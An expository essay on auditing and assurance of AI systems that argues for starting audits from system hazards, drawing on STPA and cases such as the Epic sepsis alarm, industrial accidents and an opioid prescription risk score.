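# Auditing and Assurance of AI Systems: Starting from System Hazards

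## What auditing and assurance of an AI system involve

An audit of an AI system examines the system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated criteria and ends in a reported finding. Assurance is the broader work of gathering evidence and argument to justify confidence in a claim, here that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Both practices are much older than AI. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces modern financial auditing to a British act of 1844 that made company directors issue audited accounts to investors. He traces safety auditing to the Industrial Revolution, when workers' unions wanted a way to hold employers to account. AI auditing borrows from both traditions, and as a result its terms are used inconsistently. People use "audit" for both a bias test by outside academics and an accountancy firm's review of a client's management, so readers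 learn very little from being told only that a system has been audited.

### An alarm that scores well

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, a program inside the electronic medical record that monitors patients for sepsis. Version 2 gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When a score passes the hospital's chosen threshold, the program alerts the clinical staff.

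Researchers usually evaluate such a model by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Two recent studies found good scores. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports values between 0.82 and 0.92 over 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.86 over 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area.

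Sepsis is rare, though, so most of the alerts a nurse sees are false. Only 1,049 of the Boston stays (3.3%) involved sepsis. At a threshold of 25, the model flagged 62% of them, about 650, along with 12.4% of the roughly 30,900 stays without sepsis, about 3,800. Some 14.5% of the flagged patients therefore had sepsis, or about six false alarms for every true one. Counting one score per patient also makes the model look better than it does in practice. Tuttle and colleagues also judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to a clinician's experience. The AUC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals let staff mute an alert temporarily. When the researchers simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because muting after early false alarms silenced later alerts that mattered.

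These figures come from one regional health system and from a version of the model that nobody had tuned to local patients. In the larger study of four health systems, the AUC per prediction was 0.75 to 0.85, so the drop in Boston may be unusually steep. The Boston figures also come from a model that ran silently, without showing alerts to staff, so they don't show how nurses respond to alerts. The trade publication EHRIntelligence reported that the University of Michigan paused the earlier version's alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites another study's finding that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. He attributes this to workload and alert fatigue as much as to the model.

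Now imagine a hospital that combines these facts, with a model that scores 0.86 and nurses who dismiss nearly everything it sends them.

### Audit, evaluation, certification, investigation

An evaluation, such as the Boston study, measures something. That study found 24 false alerts for every true one, but someone else has to decide whether that rate is tolerable. That decision must be made before an audit, because the auditor checks conduct against existing standards, regulations or norms.

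For the hospital, the standard could be an alert budget. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper on AI in critical care, recommends that developers agree on one with the clinical team before they train a model. In its example, software scores each patient in a 20-bed unit six times a day, for a total of 120 scores. If 5% of the scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day, and if only one alert in five is worth acting on, about five of the six are not. Suppose the unit will accept at most two alerts a day, with at least one in three (33%) worth acting on. The alert rate must then stay below 1.7%. An auditor can check a hospital against figures like these, but not against a requirement that "the model should be accurate".

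Assurance draws on both evaluations and audits. The claim that matters to the hospital is something like "staff recognise and treat developing sepsis in time", and the AUC supports only a small part of it. Engineers often set out the whole argument for such a claim, with its evidence, in a document called an assurance case. In commerce the distinction is looser, and the large accountancy firms sell "auditing" and "assurance" of AI as more or less the same service.

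Certification is an authorised body's decision to declare that a product, person or organisation meets a standard. The certificate may include permission to operate, as it does for airlines. An audit can provide the grounds for a certificate but does not grant one.

Incident investigation starts from an event and works backwards. If a patient dies of sepsis hours after a nurse dismissed an alert, investigators ask how that happened, whereas an auditor can find fault with the ward before anyone is hurt. In US aviation law, the eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*, the government's online text of the rule, lists audits, evaluations, and investigations of incidents and accidents separately among the sources of safety information that companies must maintain.

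### Who does the audit, and of what

Internal auditors work for the organisation under audit. They can read complaint logs and talk to night-shift staff, but their employer can ignore or reassign them. Contracted auditors come from outside firms such as Deloitte or KPMG, but the client pays them and usually negotiates what they may look at. Independent auditors, such as regulators and academics, have no obligations to the organisation. Mökander gives the example of Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), who showed that systems that classify faces by gender were much more accurate on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women. More independent auditors tend to have less access. Mökander observes that safety auditors of all kinds depend on the cooperation of the people they audit and often struggle to get evidence, and he expects intellectual property and privacy law to make evidence even harder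 to get for AI audits.

Auditors also differ in their motives. Mökander adopts the accounting scholar Michael Power's idea that commercial audits exist largely to produce comfort. Activist researchers want to provoke a reaction, so readers of any audit report should know which kind of auditor wrote it.

Audits also differ in what they examine. Mökander separates technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's outputs for different inputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine how the provider governs itself and manages quality. The sepsis alarm shows why the deployed system should be a separate category between the model and the organisation. Auditors of the model would run old patient records through it, and it would pass if they judged it by the usual AUC. Auditors of the deployed system would count alerts per shift, watch how nurses responded and measure the time from first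 signs of sepsis to antibiotics, and they would quickly find the problem. To learn why it had lasted, someone would have to audit the hospital as an organisation and ask who chose the threshold of 25, who reads the nurses' complaints and who has the authority to switch the alarm off.

Published research covers the deployed system least. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that studies do not consistently address who receives an alert, what score should prompt escalation and whether staff can manage the number of alerts.

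### Loss, hazard, risk and system boundary

Safety engineers have more exact terms for what could go wrong on the ward. The definitions here follow the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a method of hazard analysis.

A loss is any outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as death or lasting injury from untreated sepsis, or a leak of patient records. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions. At the hospital, one hazard is that a patient with developing sepsis goes without clinical assessment. This is a hazard even though some of these patients recover, just as a chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even when the wind blows the gas out to sea.

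Leveson and Thomas spend some time on what does not count. "The nurse is distracted" and "the model misses the case" are possible causes of the hazard, and an analyst who writes them down as hazards will tend to overlook other causes. The state must also be one to prevent, so "aircraft in flight" fails the test even though every crash begins there. They advise keeping the list to seven or ten hazards at most. Inverting a hazard then gives a safety constraint: clinicians must assess every patient with developing sepsis. The constraint leaves open whether an alarm, a blood test or a nurse's round does the job. (Aviation regulators use "hazard" more loosely, for any condition or object that could foreseeably contribute to an accident, and under that usage the distracted nurse would qualify.)

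Risk combines the severity of a hazard's effect with its likelihood. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, describes a language model whose biased text disproportionately harms some groups. She rates the severity "critical" and the likelihood "occasional", which means between one in a thousand and one in ten. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, prefers to define risk by how strongly a system's controls enforce its safety constraints, rather than by the probability of failure.

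The system boundary is the line around the parts that designers or operators can control. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear plant, engineers cannot control the wind or, usually, the position of the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. For the alarm, the boundary depends on whom one is auditing. Epic controls the model, while the hospital controls the threshold, the muting rule, the staffing and who gets the alert. Neither controls which diseases patients arrive with, which can matter a great deal. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes how sepsis alerts jumped at the start of the pandemic although the hospitals had fewer patients.

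Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same reasoning to software that predicts crime. A designer can adjust the model's outputs for fairness and stop there if the boundary includes only the model. Widening the boundary to include how police produce the data and act on the predictions brings discrimination in those practices into the analysis.

### The safety management system

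An organisation also needs a safety management system, a standing arrangement that keeps people looking for hazards during long periods when nothing has gone wrong. Aviation has an unusually explicit version. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, requires airlines to have one and is extending the requirement to charter operators and aircraft manufacturers, most of which have until May 2027 to comply. The system the FAA requires has four parts.

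The safety policy covers the safety objectives, the resources to meet them and the rules for reporting hazards. One accountable executive must sign it. Under the eCFR rule, this person controls the money and staff for the operation and keeps ultimate responsibility for its safety, so a hospital could not give the role to a data scientist.

In risk management, people describe the system, identify its hazards, assess the risks and devise controls. Before introducing a control, they must judge whether it would make the risk acceptable. The sepsis alarm is itself a control for the hazard of unnoticed sepsis.

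Assurance, in the aviation sense, checks whether the controls work in practice. It includes audits, routine monitoring, investigations and a confidential channel through which employees can report problems without fear of reprisal. Safety promotion covers training and communication. For instance, a new nurse learns what the alert is for and hears what came of last month's complaints.

In the flowchart in the FAA's *Safety Management System*, an audit finding leads to corrective action if people are departing from a control that the organisation has accepted. If the control is ineffective, or the auditors have found a new hazard, the finding goes back to the start of risk management, which in practice means back to design. If a hospital's auditors learn that night staff never open the alerts because nobody trained them, training may fix the problem. If staff do open the alerts and 24 in 25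 are false, more training won't help, and someone has to change the threshold, the model or who receives the alerts. Where another organisation is partly at fault, the rule requires the company to notify it; the hospital's equivalent would be to notify Epic.

The aviation rule does not give the board of directors a role. It requires the accountable executive to review safety performance and direct action when performance falls short. In an organisation with a board, a finding can reach the board through that executive, or through internal auditors who report to the board directly. The direct route is useful when the executive would prefer that the board did not hear, and some remedies, such as paying for a redesign or withdrawing a profitable product, may need the board's decision anyway. Senior people can still fail to act on a finding that reaches them. Leveson writes that company audits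 had identified serious risks at the Texas City oil refinery before the explosion of 2005, but did not lead to any intervention. An auditor who arrives at the hospital might therefore begin by asking for last year's findings and what happened to each.

### When the evidence arises

Much of the evidence for an audit exists only if somebody recorded it at the time. Lists of life-cycle stages vary, but eight stages are enough for the alarm.

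| Stage | Evidence for the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|
| Concept | The purpose, the losses and hazards, who is to receive an alert and what they should do |
| Data | Where the patient records came from, how the developers defined sepsis, which patients are missing |
| Training | Model versions, design choices, test scores by patient group |
| Integration | The threshold, the muting rule, trials of the alert with nurses on realistic shifts |
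| Release | Results of a silent run on local patients, who approved the launch and on what conditions |
| Operation | Alerts per shift, dismissed alerts, time to treatment, staff reports, incidents |
| Change | Reasons for each update, repeat tests, shifts in staffing or in the mix of patients |
| Retirement | The plan for switching off, what replaces the alarm, how long the hospital keeps the logs |

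Leveson argues that organisations leave too much of this work until the design is complete. By then a wrong requirement is so expensive to correct that everyone is under pressure not to find one, and assurance becomes a formality. She cites the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which concluded that the people responsible for assurance had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe and had not looked hard for ways it might be unsafe. A few accident reports are enough to establish that this happens, but not how often. Leveson also observes that accidents usually follow a change in a system or its surroundings. The pandemic, for example, changed the hospitals' patients even though nobody had changed the software. The possibility of such changes is a reason to keep collecting evidence long after release.

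Khlaaf criticises most assessments of algorithms for examining general properties of a system and ignoring the conditions in which people will use it. An auditor of the sepsis alarm could organise the audit around the model and its scores, or could start from a patient whom nobody assesses and trace every way the hospital, the software and the vendor could let that happen. The auditor would consult different people and records under each plan, and would probably reach opposite verdicts on this ward. What should auditors organise an audit around, and what evidence should they collect?

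## The theoretical case for starting from system hazards

The argument for organising an audit around hazards comes from the study of industrial accidents. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed that some technologies will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain that he looked for two properties. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled when a change in one part rapidly affects the others, leaving staff little time to intervene. In a plant with both properties, a few small faults can combine and escalate before anyone understands what is happening.

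Extra safety equipment can make this worse. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that protective measures add complexity and so cause new accidents, and that nobody should build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic.

Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's diagnosis but think his conclusion is too pessimistic, because the only remedy he considered was redundancy (backups and duplicate parts). Engineers can also replace a dangerous material or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control loosens coupling by having controllers handle separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Lifeboats are useful even though nobody has predicted every way a ship might sink.

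If Perrow is right that interactions between parts can cause accidents, an auditor who checks each part separately can miss what causes them. But Perrow assumed that some part has to fail first.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 with its parts in working order. Its legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. The engineers had written the software to treat these signals as evidence of landing, so it shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. The legs and the software were both reliable in this sense, and each would have passed a test against its own specification, but the designers had not considered how they would interact. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer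 Systems* (Leveson, 2004) puts the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in the same class of accident.

The same reasoning applies to people. A reliable operator follows the procedure, but that doesn't always prevent accidents. Dulac and colleagues cite Three Mile Island, where operators did what they were trained to do. In other cases, operators have prevented accidents by ignoring the rules, and they would score poorly in an audit that only checks compliance.

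Reliability isn't necessary for safety either. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives the example of weather prediction in aviation. The models are sometimes wrong, but crews get updated measurements and train for sudden changes in the weather, so a bad forecast rarely has to endanger a flight. Conversely, he says more accurate face recognition can do more harm if its users want to single out a group.

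Some researchers draw the opposite lesson from aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which they call high reliability organisations. They attribute these organisations' good safety records to dependable people, shared priorities and plenty of redundancy. Dulac and colleagues reply that these operations are loosely coupled and that the people in them know nearly everything technical about their work. Developers of large AI models are not in that position, so these safety records probably give them little reassurance about their own systems.

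Leveson also objects to the usual way of explaining accidents, as a chain of events that leads from a first cause to a loss. In 1995 an American Airlines flight crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot who wanted the radio beacon Rozo typed "R" into the flight computer. That letter selected a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the wrong entry, all of which fit the facts. Among them are that the crew skipped a check, that the chart and the computer used different codes for the same beacon, and that the airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate codes. An investigator looking for someone to blame will stop at the pilot and leave the charts uncorrected for the next crew.

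### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. Losses happen when the parts of a system interact in a way that violates a safety constraint. For the lander, one such constraint was that the engines keep running until touchdown.

STAMP describes control as a loop. A controller, which may be a person or a program, takes actions that affect a process. It chooses them using a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state, and feedback keeps that picture up to date. The lander's software had "landed" in its process model while the lander was still descending. Broken parts still matter in this account because a dead sensor can corrupt feedback, but so can a late report, a missing instruction or a wrong assumption that everyone shares.

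In the hospital with the sepsis alarm, the nurse is a controller and the alert is one source of feedback about the patient. After enough false alerts, the alarm stops changing the nurse's picture of a patient, so the control loop no longer works even though the software has not failed.

Managers and regulators are controllers too. In her 2026 paper, Leveson analyses a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators restarting a reactor after maintenance warmed it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, and gas built up. An automatic system closed a valve to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed, and this trapped the gas. The operators had written their own start-up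 instructions without the necessary experience, and no safety expert had reviewed them.

The regulators had inspected the plant every year, checking that Shell had the right documented procedures and making a few spot checks on whether staff used them. An inspector who had started from the hazard of a runaway reaction would have asked what prevented one, and the answer would have been an assumption about a catalyst that the plant no longer used. Similar incidents had already occurred at other Shell sites, so the information existed, though this is easier to say in hindsight.

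STPA, the hazard analysis method that Leveson built on STAMP, starts with losses, maps the system's control loops, and uses that map to find the unsafe actions that could cause those losses.

### Audits as feedback

If an organisation is itself a controller, it needs feedback about whether its safety measures work. Dobbe, in his earlier chapter on system safety and AI, names audits, investigations and reporting systems as sources of this feedback. They operate more slowly than the sensor readings or alerts that guide a controller from minute to minute. They are meant to correct the hazard analysis and detect dangerous changes before anyone gets hurt.

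An audit in this scheme checks whether people and machines keep to the safety constraints in practice and whether the reasoning behind the design still holds. The second check would have mattered at Moerdijk. Investigations make similar checks after an incident, provided that the investigators don't settle on a single root cause. Reporting systems can reveal problems earlier still, but staff stop using them when the form is confusing, when nothing happens after a report, or when they fear that someone will use the report against them.

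People behave differently when they expect an auditor, which can distort the evidence an audit collects. To address this, Dobbe follows Leveson in proposing that audits be non-punitive and cover every level of the organisation, as well as the people the system affects.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, shows what happens without such feedback. Families went into debt and lost their homes. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that a risk classification system had played a part. In Dobbe's analysis, the authorities didn't account for how a false accusation affects a household when they modeled the process they controlled, so they set no constraint to prevent that harm and had no adequate way to learn of it. An auditor could have measured the classifier's error rate without finding the harm or the missing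 safeguards.

### Intent, design faults and the operating domain

Khlaaf applies the argument to AI. She wrote her paper in March 2023 and posted it as a preprint in June 2026. Its examples are older models such as GPT-3 and Bard, but much of it still applies because she mainly criticises how AI researchers borrow ideas from safety engineering.

Khlaaf first objects that researchers confuse safety with doing what the designer wants. They often describe a safe system as an "aligned" one, meaning that its goals and behaviour match human values. To an engineer, that is a requirement, a statement of what the system is for. Safety concerns the harm a system can do to its surroundings, even when it works as intended. In Khlaaf's example from automated driving, one requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross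 a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could always meet the first requirement and still cause crashes, so developers need to analyse harm separately.

Khlaaf also thinks that AI researchers have borrowed the wrong tools. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) lists how each component can fail and with what effect. Engineers developed it for hardware, which wears out or breaks at random, at measurable rates. Software faults are systematic. They have a definite cause in the design and recur whenever the same conditions do, so counting random failures won't reveal them. Machine learning adds another difficulty, since a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf still wants engineers to use FMEA on components, but within a wider analysis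 of the whole system's behaviour.

That wider analysis requires a description of the conditions under which the system is meant to work properly. This is called the operational design domain, an idea from automated driving. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf argues that without such a description nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model, because it has too many possible uses, each with its own dangers.

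She proposes five categories for describing the domain of any AI system. One of her worked examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data under-represent some groups. When a doctor or patient uses it on non-white skin, it is more likely to miss a cancer.

| Category | What the assessor considers | Entry for the skin-cancer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, such as health, law or finance | Human health |
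| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including the people a model judges, data labellers and staff who correct its outputs | End user |
| Vector | Where the hazard enters: sensors, data, model, software, interface or deployment | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability, caste, language and race | Race |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose, such as data, computing power, staff or money | Data |

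The assessor works through every category and the ways they combine, even where no danger is apparent. The assessor scores each hazard's severity and likelihood, lists measures to reduce it, and repeats the scoring after each round of measures.

The taxonomy helps assessors raise questions that an accuracy test would not. For example, an assessor who has to name the human who checks the outputs must also say what that person is there to do. The taxonomy is less useful for setting limits. An operator can use a driving domain to decide when to switch the system off, whereas categories such as protected characteristics and assets mostly record who or what might be harmed. Khlaaf's risk scores depend on how likely an AI failure is, but she concedes that nobody has a sound method for estimating this and leaves the problem to later research. Leveson instead judges risk by the strength of the controls,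 which avoids the estimate but requires a judgement that may be just as hard to check.

### The case for testing the model

Dobbe wrote his 2025 paper in reply to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann et al., 2025), which defines the safety of an AI system mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. He thinks this confuses safety with reliability. However, there are good reasons to focus on the model.

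Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose language model and must decide whether to release it. Customers will use it for tutoring, programming, medical questions and purposes the company hasn't anticipated. Khlaaf's taxonomy has 17 fields of application and 19 protected characteristics, which make 323 pairs even without counting users, vectors or assets. An auditor who waits for a complete description of the domain will not have one by the release date. But the auditor can test the model now, and any fault the developer corrects before release will not reach the thousands of products that other companies build on it.

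Some dangers also depend very little on the setting. A model that can guide an unskilled person through a serious cyberattack is dangerous almost anywhere such a person can use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) includes deliberate misuse and theft of the model among the risks that auditors should cover, and notes that a model can cause harm even if the company never deploys it to the public. A thief who copies the model can use it without the developer's filters, monitoring or terms of use. The model's capabilities then matter more than the company's description of its intended use.

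Model tests are also comparable and repeatable. An auditor can put the same questions to ten models, and another laboratory can check the results. Hazard analysis depends much more on who does it. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues applied STPA to two AI systems in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, and they say that the team's expertise limits the results far more than in a conventional safety analysis. A regulator who wants to treat competing companies equally therefore has reason to prefer model tests.

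Advocates of system safety have answers of varying strength. Khlaaf responds to the problem of the missing domain by pointing to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than approving "vehicles" in general. She would start with specific uses and assess each one. Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He would build something simpler for many safety-critical jobs. This is sound advice for a hospital, which can decline to buy a general-purpose model, but it doesn't help a company that has already built one, because people will ask the model about their symptoms whether or not anyone has assessed it for medicine.

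The reply on dangerous capabilities is better. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws conclusions about the whole. Whether a dangerous model leads to harm depends on who can copy it, which employees can run it, what the company monitors and who can stop a release. These are all controls within a larger system, the company, and model tests give its decision-makers feedback they need. The tests remain indispensable because an organisational diagram can't show whether a model can write malicious code. Broad testing may also find an ability that nobody had listed as a hazard, which an audit that tested only for listed hazards would miss.

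A repeatable test is less useful if it leaves out what matters. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage Dobbe quotes, that existing assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. Their report also calls for system safety approaches, so the two sides disagree less than the title of Dobbe's reply suggests. The sepsis alarm is a mixed example. A better metric exposed the false alerts, but no test on old patient records could show whether a nurse would open an alert.

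Jatho and colleagues do not dismiss component tests, but they object that there is no widely adopted method for combining them into an argument about the whole system. Starting from hazards gives each test a place in that argument, though how much confidence a test result deserves is a separate, statistical question.

### Boundaries and adaptation

Another objection is that hazard analysis shares a weakness Leveson finds in event chains. She criticises event chains because the investigator chooses where they begin, but a hazard analysis also depends on where the analyst sets the system's boundary. Under the method, a vendor can include only its software and leave out the nurses, and a hospital can analyse the ward and treat the model as a given.

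Advocates can reply that testing a model alone also sets a boundary, usually without justification. A hazard analysis at least records the choice so that others can dispute it. Jatho and colleagues add that finding a loss outside the boundary can be a reason to move it. These replies are fair, but they help only if someone with a different interest can see the analysis. Dobbe says that system safety methods always redraw and impose relations of power, and he wants vulnerable people to have a say in where the boundaries are drawn.

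Adaptive systems are harder to analyse because a control diagram assumes that the analyst can say what each controller does and what information it acts on. Developers cannot read a large neural network's model of the world as they could read the lander's stored state. Retraining or new users may also change the network's behaviour. Police software that learns from arrests it helped to bring about affects its own future data. Dobbe admits that the flexibility of AI makes both process models and control structures difficult to formulate. Khlaaf notes that established ways of building confidence in software, such as formal verification, do not yet apply to machine learning.

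Leveson did design STAMP with change in mind. She describes how the pesticide plant at Bhopal, in India, drifted towards its 1984 disaster as managers cut maintenance and staff and switched off refrigeration, with no single decision to accept the danger. She recommends writing down the assumptions on which safety depends and watching for signs that they no longer hold. At Moerdijk, an alert for any change in the catalyst would have provided such a sign. This only works for assumptions that somebody has thought of. For behaviour that nobody has imagined, an organisation needs protection that works whatever the cause, such as the ability to shut the system down. A shutdown requires time, and anyone who doubts that AI will always leave enough of it has reason to share Perrow's pessimism.

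### What the theory cannot prove

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is enough to refute the claim that reliable parts make a safe system, but one accident can't show how often accidents happen this way. Leveson believes that such accidents are becoming more common, but her examples are famous disasters chosen to illustrate the point. Most harm from AI systems could turn out to come from simple model errors that a good test would catch.

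STAMP is also hard to refute with an accident report. After any loss, an analyst can find a constraint that nobody enforced, since otherwise the loss would not have happened. The theory is therefore useful for deciding what questions to ask, but poor at predicting accidents. It also does not rank the causes it uncovers, so an airline that reads all seven explanations of the Cali crash still has to decide which cause to address first.

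Safety specialists also disagree among themselves. Erik Hollnagel proposes "Safety-II" as the basis for resilient systems and contrasts it with "Safety-I", his name for what engineers do now to prevent accidents. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) replies that his account of current practice bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. An auditor cannot tell from this dispute which approach would find more hazards in a hospital.

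Theory also cannot show that a team of ordinary competence with a limited budget would find the dangerous interaction before the accident. Researchers have to test this by giving the methods to people who don't know the answer and seeing what they find. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons of hazard analysis methods exist.

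## Case studies of hazard analysis on AI systems

Leveson and Thomas (2018) teach STPA using an aircraft's wheel brakes as an example. Engineers can say exactly what a brake controller should do because they wrote its specification. No such specification exists for what a machine-learning model learns, and the people it harms may never use the software. Several research teams have still applied STPA to AI systems, and their reports indicate what the method produces and how much of that an auditor could use.

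### The four steps of STPA

In the first step, analysts agree with stakeholders on which losses to prevent. They define the system boundary, list the hazards and turn each hazard into a safety constraint.

In step two, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram that places controllers above whatever they control. Downward arrows are commands, or "control actions", and upward arrows are feedback. The diagram can start with one controller, one command and one process, and the analysts add detail as they learn more.

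In step three, analysts examine how each command could create a hazard. The handbook distinguishes four ways this can happen. An automatic brake controller, for example, can fail to brake on landing, brake during a normal take-off, brake too late after touchdown, or release the brakes before the aircraft has slowed enough to taxi. Analysts record every unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, how the action is unsafe, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. Leveson and Thomas insist on the context because engineers would never include a command that is dangerous in every situation.

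In step four, analysts identify loss scenarios. These explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, for example because of false feedback or a design error, or why a safe command might not take effect. Analysts use the scenarios to write more detailed requirements, plan tests and choose warning signs to watch for in operation.

Each unsafe action references a hazard, and each hazard references one or more losses. An auditor can therefore pick any safety requirement and ask what harm it prevents, or pick a harm and check whether anything guards against it.

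### A risk score for prescriptions

All 50 US states have programmes that monitor prescriptions of drugs such as opioids, in order to reduce addiction and overdoses. Many of them use machine learning to score each patient's risk of misusing drugs, and doctors and pharmacists check the score before they prescribe or dispense. Jatho and colleagues counted 27 jurisdictions, out of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, where such a score is a major part of the programme. Five of the seven largest pharmacy businesses also require their pharmacists to use one. A single vendor supplies much of this scoring.

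The team began with 30 possible losses and merged them into five groups:

- death, injury or disability, including untreated pain
- unequal treatment of social groups
- damage to a patient's reputation, work, family or privacy
- worse healthcare, for instance when a doctor drops a patient
- pressure on patients to break the law or seek unsafe treatment

The analysis then listed 11 hazards. For example, doctors might prescribe too much or too little, the score might leak, or a patient might give up on the medical system altogether.

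Their control structure has seven main loops, and they analysed the two they thought most important. In one, the score influences a patient's care. In the other, developers choose the data and the objective that shape the score.

The team treated the score as a command. This is debatable, because a doctor who can ignore the score is only receiving information. Leveson and Thomas would probably not worry much about the distinction. They say confusing commands with feedback rarely changes the results, because a problem that analysts miss in step three usually turns up in step four.

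The table shows how the team tested the score in step three. They replaced the handbook's question about duration with one about degree, because a score can be too high or too low but has no duration. The last column adds records that an auditor could ask for.

| Form of the action | Hazards the team linked to it | Evidence an auditor could request |
|---|---|---|
| No score, so the software shows zero | Over-prescribing to a patient who is susceptible to addiction | How often data are missing, and what the doctor then sees on the screen |
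| A score appears | A doctor drops the patient; the patient misses the most effective treatment or gives up on medical care | Treatment and dismissals before and after a practice adopted the score |
| Too early or too late | None (marked "not applicable") | The delay before a new prescription affects the score |
| Score too low | Over-prescribing; an inappropriate score; too many missed patients | Overdoses among patients with low scores |
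| Score too high | Under-prescribing; an inappropriate score; too many false alarms; the same three hazards as when a score appears | A sample of high scores checked against full medical records |

The second row is the most interesting, because the team considered that a score could be hazardous even when it is neither too high nor too low. An accuracy test would not reveal this possibility. The row on timing looks like a mistake, or at least a gap, because a pharmacist could rely on a score that omits a prescription from the same morning.

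Most of the team's entries list hazards without a context, so they are less precise than the handbook requires. A full entry for the last row might read, "The scoring software gives too high a score to a patient who needs pain relief, and the patient's doctor stops treating them."

Jatho and colleagues describe how a programme meant to prevent overdoses could cause one even when its software works as designed. The system scores patients and also adds up the scores of all the patients each doctor or pharmacist serves, which puts pressure on decisions about individuals. Some doctors may refuse a patient the best treatment to protect their own ratings. The patient, still in pain, may then buy drugs illegally, with no doctor or pharmacist to guard against an overdose.

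Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that patients with a medical need must not lose their treatment because of a score. Leveson and Thomas also recommend writing constraints for when prevention fails. Here, if a doctor drops a high-scoring patient, someone must notice and help the patient find other care. To meet these constraints, a state could hide the total scores from doctors, require a second opinion before a doctor drops a patient, or retrain the staff.

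An auditor would want to know how many patients lost their doctor soon after receiving a high score, what happened to those patients, and which official receives these figures. If nobody collects the figures, the auditor has found a missing feedback loop. The auditor should also ask to see the screen that shows doctors their own totals, which someone auditing only the model would have no reason to examine.

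### The wrong target

Jatho and colleagues consider their main finding to be a mismatch between the programmes' purpose and what the score optimises. The programmes' stated aim is to reduce opioid addiction and prevent overdoses, but according to the paper, the score is meant to minimise drug diversion, which means selling or abusing prescription drugs, or using them for purposes the prescriber did not intend. Minimising diversion serves the stated aim only if less diversion leads to fewer deaths. In national statistics, diversion and opioid prescribing fell as states adopted the programmes, while the overall rate of overdose deaths rose.

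The statistics are consistent with the scenario in which patients turn to illegal drugs, but they do not establish it. Other factors, including what illegal dealers sell, also affect overdose deaths, and the comparison has no control group. Jatho and colleagues say only that the programmes could have the opposite of their intended effect.

It is also somewhat unclear which outcome the score targets. The team had no access to the vendor's system and worked from manuals, laws, training documents and published research. They report that state manuals describe key variables as predictive of accidental overdose death, which does not fit well with a score that targets diversion. The vendor's model-training records would show which outcome the model learned to predict, so an auditor with the power to demand documents should ask for them early.

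Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already noticed the mismatch, but say that the earlier discovery took substantial research, whereas STPA revealed the problem in its first steps. The comparison isn't fair, because the team had read some of that research before they started. Still, a method that makes people write down a system's aim before looking at its objective gives them a good chance of seeing the difference.

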